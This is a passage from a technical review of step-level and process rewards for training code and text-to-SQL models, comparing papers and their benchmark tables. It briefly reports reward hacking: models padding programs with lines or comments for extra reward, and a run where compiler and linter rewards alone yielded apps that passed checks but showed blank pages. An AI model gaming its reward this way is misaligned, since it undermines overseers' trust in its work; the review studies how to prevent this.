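The PRM learns to predict these labels from the problem and the partial program. Dai and colleagues use it in two ways during training. The first is as a reward at the end of each line. For a program $y$ of $T$ lines written for problem $x$, the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{tests}}(x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{\text{PRM}}(x, y_{\le t}),$$

leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Here $y_{\le t}$ is the program up to line $t$, and $R_{\text{tests}}$ is 1 if the program passes all tests and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.25 for a failed program and 0.025 for a successful one. If the PRM predicted the labels from the example perfectly, lines 1 to 3 would each earn 0.05, and lines 4 and 5 would each lose 0.05.

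The second use of the PRM is as the starting point for the value model in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the training method Dai and colleagues use. The value model, which GRPO does not have, is trained separately to predict, at each point in the text, how much reward will follow. Starting it from the PRM improves these predictions without changing the reward.

Dividing by $T$ prevents reward hacking in which the model collects more reward by writing more lines with positive scores. Even with this division, the model could pad the program with comments, which are easier to write than correct code, so Dai and colleagues gave comments a label of 0.

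The table shows the share of problems solved, in percent, on HumanEval, on MBPP (another set of short Python exercises) and on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Benchmark | Tests only | PRM as reward | PRM as value model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 73.8 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MBPP | 62.4 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LiveCodeBench | 27.5 | 28.5 | 29.6 | 30.1 |
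| Doubao-Lite | HumanEval | 65.1 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
| Doubao-Lite | MBPP | 61.9 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Doubao-Lite | LiveCodeBench | 28.2 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 29.8 |

These models are long obsolete, but the experiment gave early evidence that line scores can add something to unit tests. Not all of the gain comes from rewarding lines, since the better value model alone accounts for 2.1 of the 2.6 points for Qwen on LiveCodeBench. The benefit appeared only in answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words). For shorter answers, the effect was neutral or slightly negative.

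Whether the PRM helped depended on which programs it was trained on. With a PRM trained on every program collected, Doubao-Lite solved 26.9% of LiveCodeBench, less than without a PRM. It reached the 29.8% in the table only when the training data was restricted to programs that failed but had a correct beginning.

A line may also be too small a unit to score. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, point out that long programs can have hundreds of lines and that the labels for them are noisy. They prompt the model to divide its program into functions. They then score each function and use the final test results to correct the rollout labels. They tested this by choosing among eight programs that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems. The function scorer reached 80.9%, a lead of about two problems over an outcome reward model, which reached 79.4%. A PRM that scores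 lines reached 78.1%, compared with 77.1% without selection.

### Damaging correct programs

Rollouts take a lot of compute, and a later repair can hide a fault. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by starting from a correct reference solution. Its system, PRLCoder, divides the solution into lines or blocks. A teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, then rewrites one segment at a time, either mutating it to change what it does or refactoring it to try to keep its behavior the same. A program runs the modified solution on the tests. If the solution passes, the new segment gets the label "chosen", and otherwise "rejected".

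A correct version of the shop's function would loop over `set(payments)`, which contains each order number once. A mutation that removes `set` brings back the double-counting. If a test includes two instalments for the same order, the mutated line is correctly labelled "rejected". The rest of the program stays fixed, so it can't compensate for the fault. But a correct line also fails if it needs a matching change elsewhere, such as when it renames a variable.

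If no test includes two instalments, the mutation passes and becomes a "chosen" example. Similarly, for the first version of their paper, Ye and colleagues used MBPP problems, which have three tests each, and found that some lines with errors passed all three. They therefore had a language model write extra tests before using the labels.

The published version applies the labels in two ways. One trains a PRM to score each segment and uses the scores as rewards in PPO. The other uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected segments, without a reward model. All the methods below start from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model. The figures are the percentages of problems solved on APPS+, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty:

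| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reference solutions | 49.1 | 19.9 | 6.8 | 30.0 |
| StepCoder, the best outcome-based method | 59.7 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 36.1 |
| PRM scores for lines, with PPO | 57.4 | 23.4 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| DPO on lines | 60.2 | 24.2 | 8.4 | 36.7 |
| DPO on blocks | 61.9 | 26.4 | 11.8 | 38.8 |

The 2.7-point gain that Ye and colleagues attribute to process supervision comes from DPO on blocks. The variant that rewards each line with a PRM scores below StepCoder. They suggest that the PRM's accuracy of about 75% may explain this weak result. The PRM in the first version was 76% accurate, apparently 84% on correct lines but only 65% on faulty ones.

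It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the step labels, because none of the outcome-based methods in the comparison used DPO. StepCoder's figures also come from its own paper. The DPO variant also led StepCoder by 0.8 points on HumanEval and 2.4 on MBPP. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 24.2%, compared with 21.4% for RLTF, another outcome-based method.

### Penalties from compilers, linters and judges

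Programming tools already report problems by line number, so a reward can use their messages without a learned PRM. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, does this for small web applications written with React, a JavaScript library. Each token receives a score for the whole program, plus penalties for problems on its own line and nearby lines.

The penalties have three sources. A compiler error costs 1 point. ESLint, a linter (a tool that looks for suspicious code without running it), takes off 0.5 for a fatal error, 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.02 for a warning. A language model that reads the code can name up to three harmful lines, at 0.1 to 0.3 each. To avoid abrupt jumps in the reward, each penalty fades with the distance $d$ from the reported line:

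$$\phi(d) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{4}\right).$$

A compiler error on line 10 counts fully on that line, 75% on lines 9 and 11, 50% on lines 8 and 12, and 25% on lines 7 and 13. The method then computes an advantage for each token instead of one for the whole answer and gives long and short answers equal weight in the group average.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, BoT-GRPO reached an 80% compile rate up to 1.9 times faster than GRPO trained with the same overall scores but no line penalties. The compile rate is the share of applications that build and render without an error message, so this result measures loud errors. A model that compared screenshots chose BoT-GRPO's applications over GRPO's in 62% to 90% of cases, depending on the stage of training. Some of those choices may reflect fewer silent errors, but others reflect layout and colour.

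Yang and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of rewards that avoids reward hacking. When the reward came only from the compiler and linter, the compile rate rose to about 74%, but the applications showed a blank page. When asked for a crop rotation planner, the model wrote a heading and two labelled input fields, followed by unfinished attributes and meaningless words. The code passed the checks but displayed nothing, so the reward had encouraged a silent error.

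Adding the code judge, a language model that reads the code, restored the quality. A further judge that looks at screenshots helped with layout and spacing, but the smallest adequate set was the compiler, the linter and the code judge. The failed run lacked both the code judge's overall score and its line penalties, so it doesn't show that penalising lines prevents the hacking.

More detailed penalties can also do harm. When the screenshot judge assigned line penalties at full weight, the compile rate ended 23.6 percentage points below its peak. The drop shrank to 2 points when the judge had to score the screenshot before seeing any code. Most of these comparisons use only one training run per configuration.

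Linters can raise scores on weak tests without making programs more reliable. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models with various rewards for whole programs. One reward came from static checking, which analyses code without running it, and another from executing tests. They evaluated the models on MBPP and on MBPP+, which adds tests for unusual inputs. Dividing the two scores shows what share of the programs that passed the basic tests failed the stricter ones:

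| Model | Before training | Static checking | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14% | 19% | 15% |
| Seed-Coder | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| DiffuCoder | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| Dream-Coder | 14% | 15% | 14% |

This share is a rough measure of the errors that basic tests miss, most of which are probably silent. For Qwen2.5-Coder, static checking raised the MBPP score from 82.5% to 86.2%, but the MBPP+ score fell from 70.9% to 69.8%. The differences for the other models are small. On HumanEval and its stricter version, static checking raised the share for two models and lowered it for the other two, in one case only marginally. It did not clearly reduce these errors on either benchmark.

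### Locating errors in programs that run

None of the three main experiments reports silent errors separately. Dai et al. and Ye et al. give the share of problems solved, and Yang et al. give compile rates and visual preferences.

*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) comes closer. On average during training, about 8% of the model's programs failed to compile or crashed, 12% had an unsuitable structure, 35% ran but failed a test, and 45% passed. Most of the identified failures were therefore silent, and the method concentrates on them. It runs the program and a reference solution on the same failing input and compares their variables after each block of code. A language model helps find the first point where the variables differ, and the penalty applies only to the code at that point.

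In one example, a program should find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 1, 3, 3, 5, it returns 4 instead of 3 because it compares numbers with `>=` instead of `>`. Its run first diverges from a correct program's run when it compares the two 3s, so the penalty falls on the comparison.

This raised the share of problems solved from 79.0% to 82.1% on HumanEval and from 67.4% to 68.9% on MBPP, compared with ordinary GRPO. When the penalty fell on a random executed block instead, the shares were 79.6% and 67.1%, so most of the benefit depends on penalizing the right block. This is the best evidence here that locating a silent error helps a model learn, although Kumar and colleagues don't report whether the 35% share shrank. The method also needs a reference solution for every problem, and it can't locate an error until a test has exposed it.

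## Rewarding table, join and clause choices in SQL

A SQL query divides more naturally into choices than into lines. The model chooses which tables and columns to use, how to join them, which rows to keep, and how to group or sort those rows. Any of these choices can be wrong without causing an error message. Four systems from 2025 and 2026 reward such choices in training. Three compare the model's choices with those in the gold query, and the fourth estimates how often a choice leads to the right result.

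### Points for the right tables and columns

Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, use the simplest kind of step reward. A program lists the tables and columns in the model's query (set $A$) and in the gold query (set $B$) and calculates their Jaccard similarity, the share of all listed items that appear in both:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In an example from Nair and colleagues, the gold query counts the female students by reading only the students table, while the model's query also joins the enrolments and courses tables. Counting tables alone, the two queries share one of three, so the Jaccard reward is 1/3. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) instead divides by the number of items in the gold query, so the model's query gets the full reward. The extra joins don't change the count here, but they can multiply rows in other queries, and only the Jaccard reward discourages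 them.

Neither version detects the double-counted total in the orders-and-payments example, because the faulty query and the correct one use the same tables and columns. The join reward that Nair and colleagues propose would also miss it. That reward compares the query's joins with the smallest set that connects the required tables, which penalises unnecessary joins, but the double-counting query has none.

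The full reward in *Reasoning-SQL* has six parts:

$$R = 3R_{\text{exec}} + 2R_{\text{judge}} + R_{\text{syntax}} + R_{\text{schema}} + R_{\text{n-gram}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

$R_{\text{schema}}$ measures the similarity of tables and columns, and $R_{\text{n-gram}}$ applies the same measure to pairs of neighbouring words. A language model judges queries that returned the wrong result by comparing them with the gold query. The syntax term gives a point to any query that runs, so it can favour silent errors over loud ones when no query in the group is correct, as can the middle level of the reward used by Yao and colleagues.

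Pourreza and colleagues added these parts one after another while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. The last column shows accuracy on BIRD when the model receives exactly the tables and columns it needs:

| Rewards | Accuracy | With the correct tables and columns supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 58.73% | 64.01% |
| Execution | 62.32% | 68.90% |
| + syntax | 62.84% | 68.97% |
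| + tables and columns | 63.10% | 69.23% |
| + word pairs | 63.75% | 69.94% |
| + judge | 64.01% | 70.66% |

Supplying the correct tables and columns adds 5 to 7 points, so choosing the wrong ones causes many errors. Rewarding the model for choosing correctly adds only 0.26 points, or about four of 1,534 questions. One likely reason is that the trained model had little left to choose. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had already narrowed down the tables and columns, and during training the researchers added any that the gold query needed but Gemini had missed.

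### Breaking a query into subqueries

Rewarding larger steps requires a query that divides into meaningful parts. In SQL, these parts can be common table expressions (CTEs), which are named subqueries at the start of a query that later parts can use like tables. A program can run each CTE with only the ones before it and check the result.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-SQL*, show why this might help with silent errors. A question asks for the five cricket players with the highest average runs per match in season 5. A model trained only with an outcome reward wrote a sensible plan, but its query joined the table of players unnecessarily. The join duplicated rows and inflated the sum of runs, while the number of matches stayed correct. As a chain of subqueries, with simplified table names, the query could look like this:

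```sql
WITH season_matches AS (
  SELECT match_id FROM matches WHERE season = 5
),
player_runs AS (
  SELECT player_id, SUM(runs) AS total_runs
  FROM scores
  WHERE match_id IN (SELECT match_id FROM season_matches)
  GROUP BY player_id
),
player_matches AS (
  SELECT player_id, COUNT(DISTINCT match_id) AS match_count
  FROM scores
  WHERE match_id IN (SELECT match_id FROM season_matches)
  GROUP BY player_id
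),
averages AS (
  SELECT r.player_id, 1.0 * r.total_runs / m.match_count AS average
  FROM player_runs AS r
  JOIN player_matches AS m ON m.player_id = r.player_id
)
SELECT p.name, a.average
FROM averages AS a
JOIN players AS p ON p.player_id = a.player_id
ORDER BY a.average DESC
LIMIT 5;
```

This version finishes adding up the runs before it looks up the players' names, so that last join can't inflate the totals.

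Weng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Reward-SQL*, reward each subquery by comparing it with the gold query. A program turns both into trees of basic operations, such as reading a table, filtering or joining. The reward after each subquery is the share of the gold query's operations that the subqueries so far have matched. If the gold query has five operations and the first subquery matches two of them, the reward is 0.4. If the next subquery matches two more, it is 0.8. Operations that the gold query doesn't contain don't lower the reward, so it doesn't discourage needless joins.

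Weng and colleagues tested the step reward with three different rewards for the whole query. All runs used a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had first learned to write chains of subqueries:

| Reward for the whole query | Spider | Spider, with step reward | BIRD | BIRD, with step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching operation trees by rule | 62.57% | 64.31% | 19.36% | 19.43% |
| Execution | 65.09% | 67.89% | 18.97% | 19.75% |
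| Comparing trees with a trained network | 68.57% | 68.67% | 20.40% | 21.97% |

The step reward raises scores in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 2.80 points. The paper highlights a larger gain of 5.87 points on BIRD, but 4.30 of those points come from the preparatory training on chains, which included rewritten gold queries from BIRD's training set. The BIRD scores are low partly because the model is small and was not given the benchmark's hints. The Spider scores come from the stricter test suites of Zhong and colleagues, which exclude most coincidental matches.

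Weng and colleagues also show two silent errors that the step reward appears to have removed. When asked for the average score of a user's posts, a model trained without the step reward averaged the scores of the user's comments. In the other case, the model assumed that the gender number for male superheroes was 1 instead of looking it up. These are two selected cases, and the paper gives no overall count of silent errors.

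### Scoring a subquery by where it leads

*Reward-SQL* trains a PRM to estimate whether a partial chain will end in the right result, rather than comparing subqueries with the gold query. The method has four parts.

**Learning the format.** The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrote 17,462 gold queries from BIRD and Spider as about 52,000 chains, which average 3.3 subqueries and give a short rationale before each one. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate these chains. A filter removed chains that were malformed or used undefined names, but it did not check whether a chain returned the right rows.

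**Labelling by tree search.** For each training question, the model explores a tree of possible chains. Each branching point is a partial chain, and each leaf is a complete query whose result is checked against the gold result. A partial chain's label is its estimated success rate, so these labels have the same limits as other rollout labels. The search found an average of 38 different complete chains per question.

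A separate model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learns to predict these labels. Its input is the question, the chain so far and the rows that each subquery returned. The rows can reveal duplicates that are hard to spot in the SQL text. The model that writes the queries apparently doesn't receive these rows. Zhang and colleagues describe this model as correcting itself from intermediate results, but in their inference procedure it writes complete candidates before the program runs the subqueries.

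**Weighting by entropy.** The PRM sometimes gives high scores to subqueries that are valid but useless, such as a redundant join. Zhang and colleagues therefore weight each score by how certain the writing model was. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, and is low when one word has nearly all the probability. The weight is

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{H_i}{\max_j H_j},$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the chain up to subquery $i$. As printed, $H_i$ is a running sum, so the weights could only fall along the chain. In the paper's worked example, however, the weight is 0.78 for the first subquery and 0.93 for the last step, so the actual calculation probably differs.

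The weights don't separate useful from useless steps well. In a manual check of 500 chains, the 184 with redundant subqueries had an average weight of 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the others. A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong join, and the weight can't help if the PRM doesn't detect the error.

**Combining the rewards.** For PRM scores $s_j$ and a chain with $d$ steps, the reward for step $i$ is

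$$A_i = R_{\text{out}} + \sum_{k=i}^{d} m_k, \qquad m_k = \frac{\sum_{j \le k} w_j s_j}{\sum_{j \le k} w_j}.$$

Here $m_k$ is the weighted average score of the first $k$ steps, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the final result is right. Suppose a chain has three equally weighted steps that score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and its final result is wrong. The running averages are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, so the steps receive 2.0, 1.1 and 0.5. GRPO then standardises these values across all the answers to the question.

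The formula doesn't divide by the number of steps, so long chains can receive more reward than short ones. For example, the first step of a failed five-step chain receives 2.5 if each step scores 0.5, while the first step of a correct two-step chain receives 2.4 if each step scores 0.7. Dai and colleagues divide their line rewards by the length of the program to prevent this. Best-of-N selection ranks candidates by the same sum, so it may also favour long chains.

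### Gains in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training the model, all with chains of subqueries. The figures are accuracies on BIRD's development set:

| Training | One answer | Best of 8, chosen by the PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.2% | 67.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 62.6% | 67.0% |
| Imitation, then process and outcome reward | 66.0% | 68.7% |

For single answers, adding the process reward to the outcome reward raises accuracy by 3.4 points, or about 52 questions. A second table in the paper, on training stability, lists 61.8% with the process reward and 59.6% without it. Both tables show a gain, but the accuracy of the combined method differs by 4.2 points between them, which is more than the gain in either table.

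The outcome-only run is also a weak baseline because it left the model slightly worse than imitation did. In other work, such as *Reasoning-SQL*, an execution reward alone clearly improves the model. In the paper's training curves, the two runs improve similarly for about 150 steps, and then accuracy declines in the outcome-only run. The process reward may therefore have helped mainly by keeping training stable, which different training settings might also achieve.

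The PRM was also better at choosing among generated answers. With eight answers per question, it reached 68.7%, compared with 67.1% for an outcome reward model and 66.6% for majority voting. With 32 answers, it reached 70.3%, although at least one answer was right for 76.1% of the questions. Generating, running and scoring 32 answers took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 0.8 seconds for a single answer.

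The advantage doesn't extend to unfamiliar subjects. On two benchmarks with scientific and medical databases, single answers from *Reward-SQL* averaged 40.2%, while Yao and colleagues' outcome-trained model averaged 44.4%. On three variants of Spider, *Reward-SQL* led 76.4% to 75.1%. The two systems use different base models, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Which errors disappeared

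Zhang and colleagues sorted the failed queries on BIRD by hand, which gives a rare view of individual error types. The table compares the original Qwen3-8B model with the full system:

| Error type | Qwen3-8B | Full system, best of 8 | Full system, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented table or column names | 96 | 6 | 4 |
| Invalid SQL | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Table selection | 100 | 65 | 62 |
| Column selection | 88 | 51 | 48 |
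| Join keys | 49 | 14 | 13 |
| Condition error | 102 | 65 | 63 |
| Filter condition | 29 | 47 | 53 |
| NULL handling | 22 | 52 | 52 |
| All other types | 185 | 177 | 156 |
| Sum of the rows | 691 | 481 | 453 |

The paper prints slightly higher totals of 699, 483 and 455, so a few errors are missing from the rows.

Invented names and invalid SQL are mostly loud errors. With eight samples, they fall from 116 to 10, which is 106 of the total drop of 210. The other types, which are mostly silent, fall from 575 to 471, or by 18%. Silent errors therefore fall much less proportionally than loud ones, and they make up almost all of the errors that remain.

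Among the mostly silent error types, the largest relative drop, about 70%, is in errors in join keys, the columns on which a query matches two tables. Errors in choosing tables fall by 35%, and errors in choosing columns fall by 42%. A chain of subqueries makes these choices visible, so the results fit the idea behind the method.

Mistakes with NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, more than double. A simple filter on a column silently leaves out rows where the value is missing, and a subquery that does this still looks normal. Part of the increase may arise because the table counts each failed query under only one type. A query that used to crash on an invented name may now run and count as a NULL error instead. Filter errors rise from 29 to 47, but condition errors, which the table lists separately, fall from 102 to 65. The two rows may describe similar mistakes, and their total falls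 from 131 to 112.

These results don't isolate the effect of the process reward, because the full system also includes imitation training and selection among eight answers. Imitation training alone raised the original model's accuracy from about 54% to 63.2%, which is more than half of the full system's improvement.

A chart in the same paper uses a better baseline, a Qwen3-8B model trained with the outcome reward. The full system made 42.6% fewer errors than that model in choosing tables, 27.2% fewer in choosing columns and 82.4% fewer in grouping. But the baseline wrote each query in one piece, so the difference still includes the effect of the chain format. A direct test would compare error types between the accuracy table's outcome-only and combined runs, which both used chains.

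### Scoring the clauses of an ordinary query

*CAPER* (Ban, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores each query's existing clauses. The `SELECT` list is one unit, `FROM` with all joins and their conditions is another, and `WHERE` is a third. Grouping and sorting form further units. A nested subquery counts as part of the clause that contains it.

To obtain labels, a version of Qwen3.5-9B that has already learned from example queries answers each training question once. What happens next depends on the answer:

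- If the result is right, a program damages one element of the query, for example by changing a comparison sign. It keeps the damaged version only if the result changes. The original clause then counts as better than the damaged one.
- If the result is wrong, the program finds the earliest clause that differs from the gold query and replaces it with the gold version. It keeps the repair if the new query runs. The gold clause then counts as better than the model's clause.

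The repair step doesn't check whether the new query returns the right result. Suppose a question asks how many pupils are older than 15:

| Clause | Gold query | Model's query |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT` | `COUNT(*)` | `COUNT(pupil_id)` |
| `FROM` | `pupils` | `pupils` |
| `WHERE` | `age > 15` | `age >= 15` |

The earliest difference is in the `SELECT` clause, but it is harmless if every pupil has a number. The repaired query still gives the wrong answer, but because it runs, the training data includes a preference for `COUNT(*)`. The published algorithm goes through every clause that differs, so it also records the real fault in `WHERE`. The labels therefore mix causes of failure with differences in style.

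Ban and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3.5-9B on 82,081 such pairs. This PRM, CAPER-9B, reads the question and the preceding clauses and scores the next clause. For an answer in the required format with $K$ clauses, the reward at the end of clause $k$ is

$$r_k = 0.5\, f_k + 0.5\, \mathbb{1}[k = K]\, R_{\text{exec}},$$

where $f_k$ is the PRM score. The execution reward arrives only at the last clause. Each clause is then credited with its own reward plus the discounted rewards of the clauses after it:

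$$G_k = r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$$

GRPO compares this sum with the sums for the $k$-th clause of the other answers. *Reward-SQL* instead pools all the steps, so early steps tend to get higher values because more rewards follow them. Comparing by position largely avoids this. But SQL puts `SELECT` before `FROM`, so a low score for a bad join also reduces the credit for a correct `SELECT` clause.

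All four models in the next table started from Qwen3.5-9B with the same supervised training. "Vote" means a majority vote over eight answers:

| Further training | BIRD | BIRD, vote | Spider test | Spider test, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.56% | 61.34% | 78.71% | 80.48% |
| Execution reward | 60.21% | 62.19% | 81.56% | 82.09% |
| Execution and token reward | 57.36% | 60.49% | 79.17% | 79.62% |
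| Execution and clause reward | 63.56% | 69.61% | 82.63% | 83.87% |

The clause reward adds 3.4 points on BIRD and 1.1 on Spider's test set. The BIRD gain equals the one Zhang and colleagues found for their process reward, but the comparison is stronger here because the execution reward alone also improved the model. With voting, the gain on BIRD is 7.4 points, which is surprisingly large. Ban and colleagues suggest that the clause reward makes the sampled answers more reliable as a group. They did not repeat the training runs because of the cost, so it's uncertain how much of any gain is due to chance. They also don't break down the remaining errors by type, so we can't tell whether silent errors in particular fell.

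The table omits Spider's development set because part of it was in the training data. The paper's breakdown of that data lists 4,323 pairs from the development set, about 5% of the total. Ban and colleagues therefore trained CAPER-9B on some of the gold queries they later used for testing. The breakdown lists no pairs from BIRD's development questions or Spider's test questions.

### Finding the faulty clause and choosing an answer

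Ban and colleagues tested whether the PRM CAPER-9B could locate errors in failed queries from the held-out 10% of their labelled data. It ranked the faulty clause first in 84.53% of cases. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B, prompted to debug the query, did so in 82.78%, compared with 25.90% for random guessing.

The small lead over the untrained model is weak evidence that CAPER-9B learned much about errors from its training. The correct answers in this test come from the same labelling procedure as the training data, which gives CAPER-9B an advantage when a label reflects only a difference in style. The test also includes only queries known to be wrong. In use, people don't know in advance which queries contain silent errors, and deciding whether a query is wrong may be harder than finding the fault.

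Other results suggest that the training is fragile. When Ban and colleagues left out either the damaged queries or the repaired ones, accuracy fell to between 22% and 26%, about the level of guessing. Not weighting pairs by how close each element of a clause is to the root of the error lowered accuracy to 45.5%. This drop is hard to explain because, under the published formulas, a clause that contains the root gets the maximum penalty, so nearly all pairs should have the same weight anyway.

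CAPER-9B can also choose among answers from models that outsiders can't retrain. Given eight answers from each of four commercial models, it beat majority voting by 0.7 to 1.6 points on BIRD and the two Spider sets. On BIRD, that range is 11 to 25 questions. In one example, a user asks for the Italian text on a trading card. The correct query must join the table of cards, which holds the English name, to the table of translations. Only one of the eight candidates had the right join, so voting failed, but CAPER-9B selected it.

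### When a correct query differs from the gold query

Most questions have several correct queries. For example, a query that averages the scores of a user's posts can join the users and posts tables or look up the user's ID in a subquery. A reward for resembling the gold query favours whichever form the annotator wrote.

According to Pourreza and colleagues, the weights in *Reasoning-SQL* ensure that no wrong query scores higher than a correct one, but correct queries can still receive different scores. A correct query that copies the gold query gets 7 points, since the judge evaluates only failed queries. Another correct query that uses the same tables and columns but shares only 20% of the word pairs would get 6.2. If a group contains three copies and this one alternative, the advantages are +0.58 for each copy and −1.73 for the alternative, so training makes the alternative less likely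 even though it is correct. With the execution reward alone, all four would score the same, and training would not favor the copies.

Even so, adding the word-pair reward raised accuracy on BIRD from 63.10% to 63.75%, so any harm was smaller than the benefit there. The token reward in the *CAPER* experiments did worse. It checks whether each word matches the gold query's word at the same position, so one extra word near the start puts every later word out of position. Accuracy on BIRD was 2.9 points lower than with the execution reward alone. This result shows the danger of crude text matching, but it is only weak evidence about token rewards from a trained scorer.

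The method of comparison matters a great deal. Weng and colleagues tested several methods on pairs of queries that people had checked for equivalence. The percentages show how often a method ranks an equivalent pair above a non-equivalent one, where guessing would give 50%:

| Method | Spider pairs | BIRD pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching syntax trees | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Matching operation trees | 84.4% | 83.6% |
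| Comparing results | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| Comparing trees with a trained network | 97.6% | 94.1% |

Syntax trees closely follow a query's wording, while operation trees come from a database tool that first simplifies and reorders the query. When Weng and colleagues added syntax-tree matching to the execution reward, average accuracy on Spider and BIRD fell from 41.3% to 39.4%. Adding operation-tree matching raised it to 43.5%. So a structural reward can help if it ignores superficial differences.

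When the model's answer is right, *CAPER* uses that answer's clauses as the good examples, even if they differ from the gold query. It compares only wrong answers with the gold query, and there the labels penalise harmless differences as well as real faults. *Reward-SQL* avoids this problem during tree search because its labels depend only on results.

But comparing results has a weakness too, because a query that filters with `>` can happen to return the same rows as one that filters with `>=`. Weng and colleagues use such a case to argue for comparing the queries' structure, which reveals the difference on any data.

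Comparing results can also reject a good answer. In the superhero example, the task is to list at least five superpowers of male heroes. The gold query takes five rows in no particular order and doesn't remove duplicates, so it can list the same power twice. The chain that Weng and colleagues present as the better answer removes duplicates, so it may return different rows.

Some newer rewards give partial credit for a query's results instead of its wording. *Think2SQL* reports that a finer-grained reward based on execution outperforms a simple right-or-wrong reward for models of the Qwen3 family. That finer-grained reward measures precision, recall and the number of rows, among other things, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*. *SQL-ASTRA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues) applies a similar idea to sessions in which a model revises its query over several turns, comparing sets of columns at each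 step. *Progress-SQL* (2026) points out that most earlier rewards judge only a single or final query.

Partial credit for results doesn't penalise a different way of writing the query, but it can reward silent errors. A query that returns 20 customers with one wrong name gets most of the credit, and a user would probably not notice the error.

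## Rewarding test plans and generated tests

Unlike most rationales, a test plan can be turned into code and run. For example, "an order paid in two instalments counts once" becomes an input, an expected output and a comparison. The reward can depend on the test result rather than how convincing the plan sounds. But the test may be wrong, especially when the same model writes both the program and the expected output.

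### What makes a test good

A good test accepts correct programs and rejects wrong ones. Suppose four programs compute the shop's total, and two tests check them with orders worth 100 and 50. Test 1 gives each order one payment, and Test 2 gives the first order two payments. The expected total is 150 in both tests.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loops over the set of paid orders (correct) | accepts | accepts |
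| Loops over the orders and skips unpaid ones (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| Adds the order's value for every payment (wrong) | accepts | rejects |
| Adds all orders, paid or not (wrong) | accepts | accepts |
| **Correct programs accepted** | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| **Wrong programs rejected** | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Test 1 is trivial because it accepts every program. Test 2 catches the double-counting but misses the error in the last program, which only a test with an unpaid order would expose. Either rate is easy to maximise alone. A test that checks only whether the function returns a number accepts every correct program, and a test with an impossible expected output rejects every wrong one.

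Recent models often do badly on both rates. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. The suites then ran on a correct program by a human and on wrong programs for the same request:

| Model | Suites accepting the correct program | Suites rejecting wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |
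| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |

GPT-5.6's suites failed to accept the correct program about 70% of the time but rejected wrong ones only 51% of the time, so failing one of these suites is weak evidence about whether a program is correct. The figures in the second column are uncertain because they cover only 7 to 20 code repositories per model. Between 11% and 24% of the suites didn't run, which may explain some of the failures.

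Faulty checks seem to be a bigger problem than missing cases. In *TestPrism* (2026), two experts sorted 286 failed attempts at writing tests. Half had faulty checks, 35% left out relevant cases, and 15% had errors in the test's own execution.

### Choosing a program by agreement

*CodeT* (2022) introduced an early way to use such tests without knowing which are right. The model writes many programs and many tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It ranks a group higher if the group passes more tests and contains more programs, then takes the final answer from the top group. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used CodeT as a baseline, with up to 500 generated tests per problem on a stricter version of HumanEval.

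*CodeT* reported clear accuracy gains on the benchmarks of its time compared with taking a single answer. The method doesn't train the model, so it has no training reward. It prompts the model for runnable tests without explanations.

Selecting programs by how many others agree with them and how many generated tests they pass works if correct programs agree with one another and incorrect ones fail in different ways. Suppose instead that six of eight programs double-count orders with two payments, and the other two are correct. Of ten generated tests, six use only orders with one payment, so every program passes them. Three expect a double-counted total, and one expects the correct total for an order with two payments. The six wrong programs pass nine tests and the two correct ones pass seven, so the wrong group is larger and also passes more tests.

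### Training a coder and a test writer together

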